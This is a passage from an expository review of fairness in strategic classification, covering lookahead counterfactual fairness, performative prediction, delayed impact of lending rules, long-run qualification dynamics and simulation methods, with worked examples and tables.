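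Equal changes in u can also widen the gap between a person's outcomes in the two worlds. Suppose y = Au, where A is 1 in one world and 2 in the other. Someone with u = 1 has outcomes of 1 and 2, a gap of 1. If they raise u by 1 in both worlds, their outcomes become 2 and 4, a gap of 2.

### A predictor that closes the gap

To close the gap, the two versions of a person need different incentives. Zuo and colleagues show how to provide them in a linear model with features xᵢ and an outcome y:

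xᵢ = αᵢuᵢ + bᵢA

y = w·x + γu_Y

Here bᵢ is the effect of group membership on feature i, and u_Y is a background variable that affects only the outcome. Let y̌ be the person's counterfactual outcome, the one they would have had in the other group. The score is

f = p₁y̌² + p₂y̌ + p₃ + q(u)

where q can be any function of the background variables.

Let s = (w₁α₁)² + … + (w_dα_d)² + γ², where d is the number of features. This is the squared length of the gradient of y with respect to the background variables, so a step of η times that gradient raises y by ηs. The gradient of y̌ is the same, because group membership only adds a constant. The slope of the score with respect to y̌ is 2p₁y̌ + p₂, so after the person responds,

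y′ = y + ηs(2p₁y̌ + p₂) + the effect of q

In the other world the two outcomes swap places:

y̌′ = y̌ + ηs(2p₁y + p₂) + the same effect of q

Subtracting the first from the second gives

y̌′ − y′ = (1 − 2p₁ηs)(y̌ − y)

Zuo and colleagues define T = 1/(ηs), so the first factor becomes 1 − 2p₁/T. This factor is zero when p₁ = T/2, and both versions of the person then have the same outcome, y + y̌ + c, where c collects the terms that are the same in both worlds. Any p₁ between 0 and T narrows the gap between the two outcomes and so satisfies relaxed LCF.

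The table works this out for someone whose outcome is 1 and whose counterfactual outcome is 2. It leaves out c.

| Predictor | Outcome after adapting | Counterfactual outcome after adapting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactually fair | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p₁ = T/4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| p₁ = T/2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| p₁ = 3T/4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5, reversed |

The squared term narrows the gap because its slope is steeper for people whose counterfactual outcome is higher. A person held back by their group membership therefore has more reason to improve than their counterfactual self. Zuo and colleagues prove that other convex functions of y̌ also narrow the gap, as long as their slope does not change too quickly.

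A predictor can satisfy LCF even when it leaves people worse off. For example, if outcomes can be negative, someone with outcomes of −1 and −2 in the two worlds ends at −3 + c in both, which is worse than both starting outcomes if c is less than 1.

To train the predictor, the decision-maker estimates the structural equations from past records. It then draws likely values of each person's background variables and calculates y̌ for each draw. It sets p₁ to T/2 and chooses p₂, p₃ and q to predict people's present outcomes as accurately as possible.

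The resulting score is not counterfactually fair because it depends on y̌, which differs between the two versions of a person. Whenever present outcomes differ, a decision-maker in this linear model has to choose between equal predictions now and equal outcomes later. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) finds a similar tension in the choice of treatments. At most one policy is counterfactually fair in both its actions and their outcomes, and it exists only under restrictive conditions.

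### When only some causes count as unfair

Sex might affect law school grades through obstacles at school and through students' choice of undergraduate subject. A law school might want to correct for the obstacles but not the choice. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes earlier measures that separate such effects. Some distinguish direct from indirect effects, and others measure effects along particular causal paths.

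Path-dependent LCF applies the same idea to outcomes after adaptation. The decision-maker lists the unfair paths from group membership to the outcome and calculates a counterfactual outcome by changing only the features on those paths. This counterfactual outcome replaces y̌ in the score, and setting p₁ = T/2 then removes the unfair part of the gap.

A drawback is that the same algebra doubles the part of the gap that comes through acceptable paths. Suppose a woman's outcome is 1 and would be 2 if she were a man, with 0.6 of the difference coming through unfair paths and 0.4 through acceptable ones. Her path-dependent counterfactual outcome is 1.6, so she ends at 2.6 + c. As a man, she would start at 2 with a path-dependent counterfactual outcome of 1.4, and end at 3.4 + c. The unfair difference is gone, but the acceptable one has grown from 0.4 to 0.8.

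### Tests with simulated responses

Zuo and colleagues compared their predictor with one that had no fairness requirement and with a counterfactually fair one that used only background variables. They tested all three on 1,000 synthetic data points with ten features and on 21,791 law school records with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the law school data, people could change only their knowledge. η was 10 in both tests. The error is the mean squared error in predicting outcomes before adaptation, and the gap is the average difference between a person's actual and counterfactual outcomes after adaptation.

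| Data | Predictor | Error | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ordinary | 0.036 | 1.296 |
| Synthetic | Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 |
| Synthetic | LCF, p₁ = T/2 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Law school | Ordinary | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Law school | Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Law school | Relaxed LCF, p₁ = T/4 | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Law school | LCF, p₁ = T/2 | 0.529 | 0.000 |

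In these tests, Zuo and colleagues calculated each response to a score with the gradient rule rather than observing real people, and they used the same η that they had used to set p₁. A remaining gap of zero therefore confirms the algebra and the code, but it is not evidence about how students would behave.

On the synthetic data, group membership changes everyone's outcome by 1.296. A counterfactually fair predictor cannot reflect this difference, so even a prediction halfway between a person's two possible outcomes misses by 0.648. This miss contributes 0.42 to the predictor's total squared error of 0.520. The LCF predictor is much more accurate because the background variables and y̌ together reveal a person's group, which counterfactual fairness forbids a predictor from using.

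Accuracy also depends on how much people respond. With the synthetic parameters, p₁ has to be about 0.057 when η is 10 but 0.57 when η is 1. When people respond less, the squared term has to add more curvature to the score, which makes accurate prediction harder.

The law school test is weak because the original gap was small. First-year grades run from −4 to 4, and changing a student's sex moved the outcome by only 0.026. Kusner and colleagues had already found that sex had little effect on grades in these data, while race had a clear effect. The LCF predictor's error was 0.033 higher than the counterfactually fair predictor's, but this difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.05 in each error.

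A third test predicted loan size, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The gap fell from 11.8 under the counterfactually fair predictor to 5.9 with p₁ = T/4 and almost zero with p₁ = T/2. The squared error rose by about 5% from that of the counterfactually fair predictor, which was already nearly twice the ordinary predictor's. Loan size is an odd choice of outcome, since it does not show whether the borrower can repay.

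Results were less encouraging when the causal model was not linear. In one synthetic test, the outcome was a concave function of the background variable and group membership. The new predictor left a gap of 0.124, compared with 1.084 under the ordinary predictor, but its squared error was 5.3, compared with 0.012 for the ordinary predictor and 0.329 for the counterfactually fair one. Its typical error was therefore 2.3, about twice the gap under the ordinary predictor.

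In another test, group membership multiplied the features. The remaining gap was 17.5 under the ordinary predictor, 11.2 under the counterfactually fair one and zero under the new one. Zuo and colleagues describe 11.2 as a 36% improvement, but only relative to the ordinary predictor. If the background variables ran from 0 to 1, as in the main synthetic test, the published parameters imply an average gap of only about 2.2 before anyone adapted. In that case, both the ordinary and the counterfactually fair predictors would have made the gap several times wider.

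### What the method needs to know

The decision-maker has to know η. If it sets p₁ using an estimate η̂ and the true value is η, the gap is multiplied by 1 − η/η̂. When people move half as far as expected, the predictor removes only half of the gap. When they move twice as far, the gap reverses but stays the same size, and when they move three times as far, it reverses and doubles.

Step sizes may also differ between groups. Take the person with outcomes of 1 and 2 again, and suppose that the decision-maker has set p₁ correctly for the other group, but the person's own group has half that group's step size. The person ends at 2 + c/2, while their counterfactual self ends at 3 + c. If c is positive, the method has widened the gap from 1 to 1 + c/2.

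A student would also need to know the slope of a score that depends on y̌, the grade she would have had as a man, and to realise that studying raises y̌ along with her real grade. If she treats y̌ as fixed, she and her counterfactual self both respond only to q(u), and the gap between them does not change.

The causal model is harder still to establish. Suppose women's grades follow the same bell curve as men's but are 0.3 lower on average. One model might imply that a woman near the top of the women's distribution would be near the top of the men's if she were a man, while another implies she would be near the bottom. The two models fit the records equally well but give very different values of y̌. Even if an experiment could assign sex at random, it could not distinguish them, because nobody's grade is observed both as a woman and as a man.

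Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" and treat them as provisional conjectures. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, stress that counterfactual fairness depends on outcomes nobody can observe and on substantial assumptions. These assumptions affect LCF more directly than ordinary counterfactual fairness because y̌ goes into the score, so a mistake in the causal model changes the incentives people face.

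Some also dispute that race and sex can be causes, since nobody can intervene to change them. Kusner and colleagues reply that intervening on race or sex stands for a set of more specific interventions, such as changing the name on a job application, which experimenters can carry out. The choice of intervention matters because changing the name on a woman's application leaves her marks the same, whereas if she had been a boy from birth, all of them might be different. *It's about time* examines how far back the imagined change should go and finds that going back further generally makes the fairness requirement stronger.

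### Equal outcomes through unequal incentives

Even with a perfect causal model, LCF treats people differently according to their group. Consider two real people from different groups with identical background variables, the first with y = 1 and y̌ = 2 and the second with y = 2 and y̌ = 1. With p₁ = T/2, the squared term makes the first person's reward for the same extra learning twice as large as the second's. A decision-maker could defend this as compensation for a disadvantage, but the second person could fairly object that the reward for studying depends on sex or race.

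Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which people choose whether to become qualified and the decision-maker can vary the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit. Groups can then have equal error rates, and people who receive a positive decision can be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, even when becoming qualified is harder for one group than another. The method first adjusts the classifier to equalize error rates, then sets the stakes so that equal shares of each group choose to become qualified.

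The drawback may be that identical decisions have different consequences for different groups, which Penn and Patty call a form of unequal treatment. They point out that institutions already accept something similar in means-tested benefits and in fines that rise with income. But those policies depend on a person's income, while the LCF predictor depends on an estimate of what the person's life would have been like in another group.

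LCF also doesn't account for the effort needed to reach the equal outcome. In the worked example with c = 0, the disadvantaged version of the person starts at 1 and has to improve by 2, while their counterfactual self has to improve by only 1. If no other term in the score affects their response, the disadvantaged version's step is twice as long and, with a squared-distance cost, takes four times the effort.

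Some later work judges fairness by effort instead. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure the least effort each rejected applicant would need to get approved, and check whether average effort is the same for each group. On mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the classifier satisfied standard fairness measures. Training the classifier to equalise effort cut the difference by more than 50% when each feature changed separately. When a causal model let changes to one feature affect others, the difference fell by more than 90%, but accuracy fell more and expected credit losses rose.

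That comparison is between group averages. A counterfactual version tests whether the same person would have faced the same cost in another group. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) accepts that such measures are important but objects to calling them measures of effort, because they depend on where the classifier's boundary is. It argues that effort should depend only on a person's own history. On this view, the work a student has already done to earn her marks should count. LCF ignores that work, because q(u) treats two students with the same background variables the same way, however hard each of them worked.

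## Theory of repeated adaptation and retraining

Lookahead counterfactual fairness covers one round, in which a decision-maker publishes a score and people respond. Most lenders and employers then collect new records, retrain the classifier on them and publish the new version, and people respond again. Each classifier therefore partly shapes the data used to train the next one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this loop. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is the special case in which people change the data by adapting to the classifier.

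### Stable and optimal classifiers

Let θ stand for the weights of the classifier and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes once people have responded to it. Retraining replaces θₜ with θₜ₊₁, the weights that best fit D(θₜ). A classifier is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same weights. It is performatively optimal if no other classifier has a lower average error when each is evaluated on the data it produces. A decision-maker who moves first in the game with individuals and anticipates their responses would therefore choose an optimal classifier, whereas one who only retrains uses their responses to the current classifier without anticipating how they will respond to the next.

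Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can be recast as a loan. Suppose applicants are either strong (X = 1) or weak (X = −1), in equal numbers. The lender's score is 0.5 + θX. Better scores bring better terms, which make repayment more likely, so the true chance of repaying is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The table compares three choices of θ by their mean squared error.

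| Classifier | θ | Strong applicants: score / true chance | Weak applicants: score / true chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone responds | 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.183 |

The stable scores equal the repayment probabilities that result from using them. The optimal scores are more extreme than the probabilities they produce, but they have the lowest error because more extreme scores make repayment easier to predict. This is partly because they make weak applicants less likely to repay, so the classifier that minimizes the lender's error is not the best one for those applicants.

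### When retraining converges

A one-dimensional example shows how retraining can settle down or run away. Suppose people's features average μ before they adapt. The score is θx, so its gradient is θ, and the gradient response raises everyone's feature by ηθ. The decision-maker then sets θ to the new average feature, which minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². This is an artificial way to choose a weight, but it gives a simple rule:

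θₜ₊₁ = μ + ηθₜ

With μ = 1 and η = 0.5, the weights are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and each round of retraining halves the distance to the limit of 2. With η = 1.2, they are 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. A stable point still exists at μ/(1 − η) = −5, but each round moves the weight further from it.

The general theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the population changes when the classifier does:

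distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The distance here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance people must move to turn one population into the other. β and γ describe the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most β per unit of change in the weights or the data, and γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two classifiers by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting classifier.

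For a linear score, the sensitivity ε equals the gradient step size η. A person at x moves to x + ηθ under weights θ and to x + ηθ′ under weights θ′, so the two positions are η‖θ − θ′‖ apart for everyone. If some features cannot change, the distance is the same or smaller. In the one-dimensional example, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is η < 1.

This equality does not hold for people who follow the gradient of a logistic score, because their steps also depend on where they start. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a logistic classifier, but the people in their example respond to the weighted sum inside the classifier, which is linear.

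The theorem needs all of its assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give cases in which retraining fails to converge when the loss is not curved enough, when its slope jumps, or when ε reaches γ/β. Sometimes there is no stable point to converge to. For example, if an outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions is missing, which leaves open that retraining may converge anyway.

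A decision-maker can make convergence more likely by adding a penalty on large weights, which raises γ but makes the model fit the data somewhat less well. Training on several past rounds of data together can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that this method converges under a somewhat different sensitivity condition. With two rounds, the proof covers populations about 15% more responsive, by the paper's measure, than it does with the latest round alone. This advantage disappears at five rounds, and beyond that the proof covers fewer cases.

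All this assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current classifier. In the linear example, people start each round from their original features, as they would if new applicants arrived every time. If the same people returned and kept their earlier changes, the weights would not converge for any positive η. At η = 0.5, the first five would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38.

### What a stable classifier can get wrong

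A stable classifier fits the data it produces as well as possible, but another classifier might produce data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss does not change too fast with the data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the sensitivity ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining is sure to converge but may converge to the worst classifier available.

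For example, let the loss be ½θ² − θz, where θ is the classifier's parameter and z is a measurement that averages 0.75θ after people respond. The best fit to the current data is 0.75 times the current θ, so retraining shrinks θ towards 0. After people respond to θ, the average loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining therefore raises the loss once people respond, even though the new classifier has a lower loss than the old one on the latest data.

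Stability also does not imply that people have improved. In the strategic version of the theory, people's qualifications stay the same when their features change. At the stable point θ = 2 in the earlier example, everyone has raised their feature by 1, but nobody is better qualified. The definition does not distinguish between groups, so a classifier can be stable even if one group needs far more effort or money than another to be accepted, or if hardly anyone from one group is accepted.

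### Gaps under repeated gradient response

Under the gradient model, the change in a gap between groups after one round may not predict later changes. In the earlier example, the score is logistic with η = 4, and everyone in group A starts at 0 and everyone in group B at −2. Suppose people now keep their changes and respond again. The decision-maker either leaves the score fixed or recentres it each round on group A's new position, so that A always scores 0.5.

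| Rounds of adaptation | Gap with a fixed score | Gap with a recentred score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 4.18 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 5.12 |

With a fixed score, the gap widens at first because B starts where the curve is flat. B then catches up as it climbs into the steep part and A reaches the flat top. With a recentred score, A stays on the steep part indefinitely and B falls further down the flat tail. If a decision-maker keeps raising its standards to match the leading group, a gap that would otherwise have been temporary can keep growing.

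The main theorems on long-run gaps use models other than the gradient model. In these models, people change because of the effect of the decision itself, because of their expectations, or by imitating others.

### Loans that lower later scores

A loan changes a borrower's credit score even if the borrower makes no effort to adapt. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of this. Each applicant has a chance ρ of repaying, which depends on their score. In the paper's main illustration, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

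75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. The scores of people whom the lender refuses stay the same on average.

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment probability of ρ = 0.8. If it maximises profit, it lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise. Demographic parity, which requires it to lend to the same share of each group, may make it lend to people who are less likely to repay. Suppose that in a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. If the lender starts with the safest applicants, the group's average score changes as follows.

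| Share who get a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.8 |
| 70% | +5.3 |
| 90% | −2.3 |

Some extra lending helps the disadvantaged group, but a larger increase helps it less than having no fairness rule would, and a still larger one lowers the group's average score. The lender is most likely to lend too much when the disadvantaged group is small, because it then loses less by lending more freely to that group than by turning away good customers in the larger one.

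Using US credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues find that requiring equal lending rates lowers the average score of Black borrowers when a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. When a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the average score does not fall, because the lender lends less to everyone. Equal opportunity avoids the decline in both cases, but it can sometimes make a lender offer fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. If the lender underestimates that group's ability to repay, both fairness rules do better, because the lender was turning away people who would have gained from a loan.

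These conclusions require knowing how loans affect borrowers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with that knowledge could drop the fairness rule and choose the policy that raises the group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that means lending to 50%. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes the requirement by estimating later effects from records of outcomes under an earlier classifier.

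A fairer rule may also cost the lender less over time. A loan to someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If it leaves that person a better prospect next time than a refusal would, the lender gains from lending slightly below break-even. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines such lending dynamics with performative prediction and proves a theorem based on this idea. If the fairness goal is to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, and the break-even condition holds for that group, then for any policy that gives fairness too little weight, a fairer one would have served at least one side better and neither side worse. If the goal is to equalise the groups, which can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged one, the result also requires the lender's gain on one group to exceed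 its loss on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender that counts only wrong decisions can also gain when people's qualifications fall. For example, someone whose score has collapsed after a default is easy to classify correctly.

### When people qualify only if it pays

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, give people a choice about becoming qualified. Each person compares the cost with how much being qualified would raise their chance of acceptance, and invests if

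w × (acceptance rate of qualified people − acceptance rate of unqualified people) > cost

where w is the value of acceptance and both rates are for the person's own group. The decision-maker then chooses the most profitable rule for the new population, and the next people decide whether to invest.

If some rule can identify every qualified person in every group, the only equilibrium in which anyone invests is also the best one. This result can fail when each group needs a different rule but the decision-maker has to use one for both. Suppose qualified people have marks from 50 to 100 in group 1 and from 70 to 100 in group 2, and unqualified people have marks below those ranges. Marks are evenly spread within each range, acceptance is worth 0.5, investment costs are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the groups are the same size. The decision-maker gains as much from accepting a qualified person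 as it loses from accepting an unqualified one.

| Shared cutoff | Group 1 qualified | Group 2 qualified | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Stable |
| 58.3 | 42% | 42% | Unstable |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Stable |

At a cutoff of 50, two-sevenths of the unqualified people in group 2 are accepted, so people in that group have less reason to qualify. At 70, two-fifths of the qualified people in group 1 are rejected, which gives group 1 less reason to qualify. Each cutoff is the most profitable one for the population that results from it. The balanced equilibrium is unstable, since a slight lead for either group makes the decision-maker favour that group's cutoff.

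With other numbers, the cutoff can cycle. If the dividing lines are 30 and 50 and acceptance is worth 0.7, a cutoff of 30 leads to qualification rates of 70% and 42%. The most profitable cutoff is then 50, which leads to rates of 50% and 70% and makes 30 the most profitable cutoff again. This case meets the paper's conditions for two stable equilibria, but under the paper's own model neither cutoff is stable. Liu and colleagues find cycles in a version with several normally distributed features, when the loss from accepting an unqualified person exceeds the gain from accepting a qualified one.

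A separate cutoff for each group solves the problem in the table, and half of each group qualifies. Separate cutoffs are less reliable when no rule can separate qualified from unqualified people even within a group. A group with few qualified members may then face a rule so strict that hardly anyone invests, and a shared rule might have served it better. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified creates a better equilibrium for the group that receives the subsidy, but retraining may not reach that equilibrium, and other groups may invest less. This subsidy pays for real qualifications, unlike the subsidies for gaming that Hu and colleagues studied.

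### Whether acceptance helps or demotivates

Being accepted may change how likely someone is to be qualified later. A job can teach skills, or a secure place can remove the reason to keep making an effort. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) allows for both effects. In its model, a person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now and whether they were just accepted.

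Suppose the decision-maker accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. After a refusal, 10% of unqualified people become qualified and 70% of qualified people stay qualified. After an acceptance, the figures are 30% and 90%. If the decision-maker accepts 20% of the group, 35% of the group is qualified in the long run. Accepting half the group raises that share to 50%. If acceptance demotivates people instead, and we swap the two pairs of figures, raising the acceptance rate from 20% to 50% lowers the long-run qualified share from 65% to 50%.

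Zhang and colleagues prove that whether a fairness rule works can depend on this difference. They consider groups that react differently to decisions but whose equally qualified members have the same distribution of features. Demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged when acceptance helps people qualify, but widen it or leave it unchanged when acceptance demotivates them. Neither rule reverses which group is more qualified in either case.

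The results are different when the groups react in the same way but have different features. Equal opportunity then narrows the gap in qualification if acceptance helps, unqualified people in one group tend to have lower feature values, and accepting a qualified person is profitable enough. Under the same conditions, demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse which group is ahead. If two groups with different features would have ended up equally qualified without a fairness rule, imposing either rule makes them unequal.

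These theorems compare equilibria and assume each rule has only one. The population may not reach it, because qualification rates can swing back and forth instead. Zhang and colleagues also show two ways to raise long-run qualification in both groups. One is to loosen cutoffs when acceptance helps and tighten them when it demotivates people. The other is to give people support that makes them more likely to become or stay qualified after a decision. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) notes that Zhang and colleagues do not show how such support might make the groups more equal.

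### Imitation

The applicants in Lv and colleagues' method copy people who have been accepted. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, instead model unqualified people who copy qualified ones, whether or not the classifier has accepted them. They can cheat, for example by paying a qualified impostor to sit an exam, or try to learn what qualified people know. Cheating risks detection, and learning may fail. Before counting costs, the advantage of cheating is

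(1 − q)(F_fail − F_qual) − d(1 − F_qual)

where q is the chance that learning succeeds, d is the chance of detection, and F_qual and F_fail are the chances that a qualified person and a person whose learning failed fall below the cutoff. Suppose q is 0.5, F_qual is 0.2 and F_fail is 0.6. With a 10% chance of detection, the advantage is 0.12, so people cheat even if it costs up to 0.12 more than learning. At 30% it is −0.04, and cheating has to be cheaper.

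Xie and colleagues prove that raising the cutoff always makes unqualified people more likely to cheat if q and d add up to at least 1. Otherwise, as the cutoff rises, cheating first becomes more common and then less common.

That model covers one round. Raab and Liu (2021) study imitation over many rounds and the gaps it leaves between groups. A small calculation shows how such a gap can last. Let s be the share of a group that is qualified, and suppose people copy members of their own group who are doing better. A standard equation for imitation is

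ds/dt = s(1 − s) × (payoff of qualified people − payoff of unqualified people)

The logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s) therefore grows at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs. If two groups face the same classifier and costs and have the same feature distributions, this difference is the same for both, so the ratio of their odds never changes.

If 80% of one group and 50% of the other are qualified at the start, their odds of being qualified are 4 and 1. Retraining may eventually produce a classifier under which people do equally well whether or not they are qualified, and they then stop changing. The qualified shares are 89% and 67% if the odds in both groups have doubled by then, or 67% and 33% if they have halved. The groups differ only in their starting shares, yet the gap disappears only if everyone in both groups ends up qualified or nobody does.

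### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

So far, we have assumed that the decision-maker learns who was really qualified. In practice, a lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. It may fill in the missing labels with the classifier's own decisions. Xie and Zhang also studied the long-run effects of this practice in 2024.

Suppose applicants' marks before coaching are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and coaching can add up to 20 marks without making anyone better qualified. Each round, the decision-maker adds the new applicants to its records and gives everyone it accepted the label "qualified". It then calculates the share of all its records with that label and sets the cutoff so that the same share of uncoached applicants would pass.

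| Round | Records labelled qualified | Cutoff | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 40 | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 33 | 87% |
| 4 | 72% | 28 | 92% |

The share of applicants who are qualified is always half. Coaching gets some unqualified people accepted and falsely labeled as qualified, which makes the population look better than it is, so the cutoff falls. The records don't reveal the mistake, because every label agrees with the decision that produced it. Liu and colleagues mention a general remedy for missing outcomes, which is to accept a small random sample of applicants and give their results extra weight. That provides real labels, but the decision-maker has to accept some people it expects to fail.

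### Promotion and relegation

Repeated decisions can also give people a reason to improve even when gaming is easier. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of tests arranged in levels, with larger rewards at higher levels. Passing moves a person up a level, failing moves them down, and a result in between leaves them where they are. Improvement and gaming raise the test result equally, but only improvement carries over to the next round.

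In a single round, people would always choose the cheaper option and game. Over many rounds, improvement today saves some of the effort needed tomorrow. If people keep a fraction k of what they learn, value next round at a fraction v of this one, and pay c for a unit of improvement, the effective cost of that unit is

(1 − vk)c

Huang and colleagues prove that nobody improves if the effective cost of improvement exceeds the cost of gaming, however the decision-maker sets the tests. Suppose improvement costs 1, gaming costs 0.4 and v is 0.9. If people keep 80% of what they learn, the effective cost of improvement is 0.28, and suitable tests can make improving worthwhile. If they keep only half, the effective cost is 0.55, which exceeds the cost of gaming, so nobody improves under any tests.

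Reaching a higher level may itself improve people's skill, as when a teacher gives more attention to a student who did well. This allows the decision-maker to set harder tests, but it can also encourage gaming when a test is easy. If people keep 80% of their skill each round and the higher level adds 0.2, someone who makes no further effort there settles at a skill of 1. When the test requires less than that, people have reason to game their way in, because the higher level will then raise their skill past the threshold. When it requires far more, they game or give up. Between these extremes, people close enough to the threshold improve honestly. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a series of suitably spaced tests can lead a person to any level through improvement alone.

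The model follows one person up a ladder that is fixed in advance, so it does not show whether two groups would climb at the same rate. The same test could encourage one group to improve and another only to game it, if the second group starts further below the threshold or forgets more between tests because it has fewer chances to practise.

### Why the models disagree about gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what changes a person. For example, lowering the cutoff for a disadvantaged group helps under different conditions in different models.

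| Model | What changes people | Lowering the cutoff helps if |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2018) | Repaying or defaulting on a loan | The extra borrowers are likely enough to repay |
| Liu and colleagues (2019) | The expected reward for qualifying | The newly accepted marks are more common among qualified people than unqualified ones |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | The experience of acceptance or refusal | Acceptance makes people more likely to qualify later |

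These conditions can conflict. A loan may help most recipients, while a lower cutoff makes qualifying less worthwhile for people who have not yet applied. If a model includes only one of these effects, adding the other might reverse the choice of policy.

The models also differ in how much the past matters. People who invest rationally respond only to the current rule, so two groups with the same costs and feature distributions become equally qualified after one round, wherever they started. Under imitation, a past difference in qualification can keep the same two groups unequally qualified forever. Equalising costs would therefore be a sensible remedy for gaps sustained by unequal costs, but would do nothing for gaps that persist only because of a past difference.

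The results cover different lengths of time and measure the gap between groups differently. The 2018 lending model measures the change in average credit scores after one decision, while the models of investment and of acceptance compare qualification rates at equilibrium. The example of repeated gradient response shows that a gap can widen for two rounds and then narrow, so a one-round result and a long-run result can show opposite effects and both be correct. Guldogan and colleagues' simulations of equal improvability compare the groups' whole distributions of features.

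## Simulations on real and synthetic data

To test these theories directly, a decision-maker would have to deploy a classifier, wait for people to respond and follow their outcomes, perhaps for years. Most papers simulate the response instead. The usual design has four steps:

1. Take a fixed dataset of features and outcomes, and train a classifier on it.
2. Fit a second model to the data as a stand-in for the labelling function h.
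3. Move each record to new features with an assumed response rule, such as the gradient response.
4. Use the stand-in to calculate the outcome at the new features, and compare it with the old one.

The stand-in is necessary because the data contain no outcomes for simulated moves. If a simulation moves the loan applicant from (5, 3) to (4, 3.6), the records don't show whether that applicant would then repay. A model has to predict repayment, and its predictions may be based on correlations in the records that aren't causal effects.

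The standard set-up that *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes treats all adaptation as gaming, so people's outcomes stay the same when they adapt. Simulations that make this assumption don't need a stand-in for people's outcomes after adaptation.

### Lookahead regularisation

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed the gradient response as one part of a training method called lookahead regularisation. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the prediction error during training. Here the penalty applies when following the predictor's slope might leave people worse off. The method chooses f to minimise

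Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σ max{0, yᵢ − ℓᵢ′}

The first sum is the ordinary prediction error on people's current features. In the second sum, ℓᵢ′ is a cautious estimate of person i's outcome after the gradient step, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

The cautious estimate, ℓ′, is the bottom of a range produced by a separate interval model. For any set of features, the range should contain the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose someone's outcome is 0.6 now, and the range after their step runs from 0.5 to 0.9. They will probably improve, but they still add 0.1 to the penalty because the bottom of the range is below 0.6. Ranges are wide where data are scarce, so the penalty discourages slopes that would lead people there.

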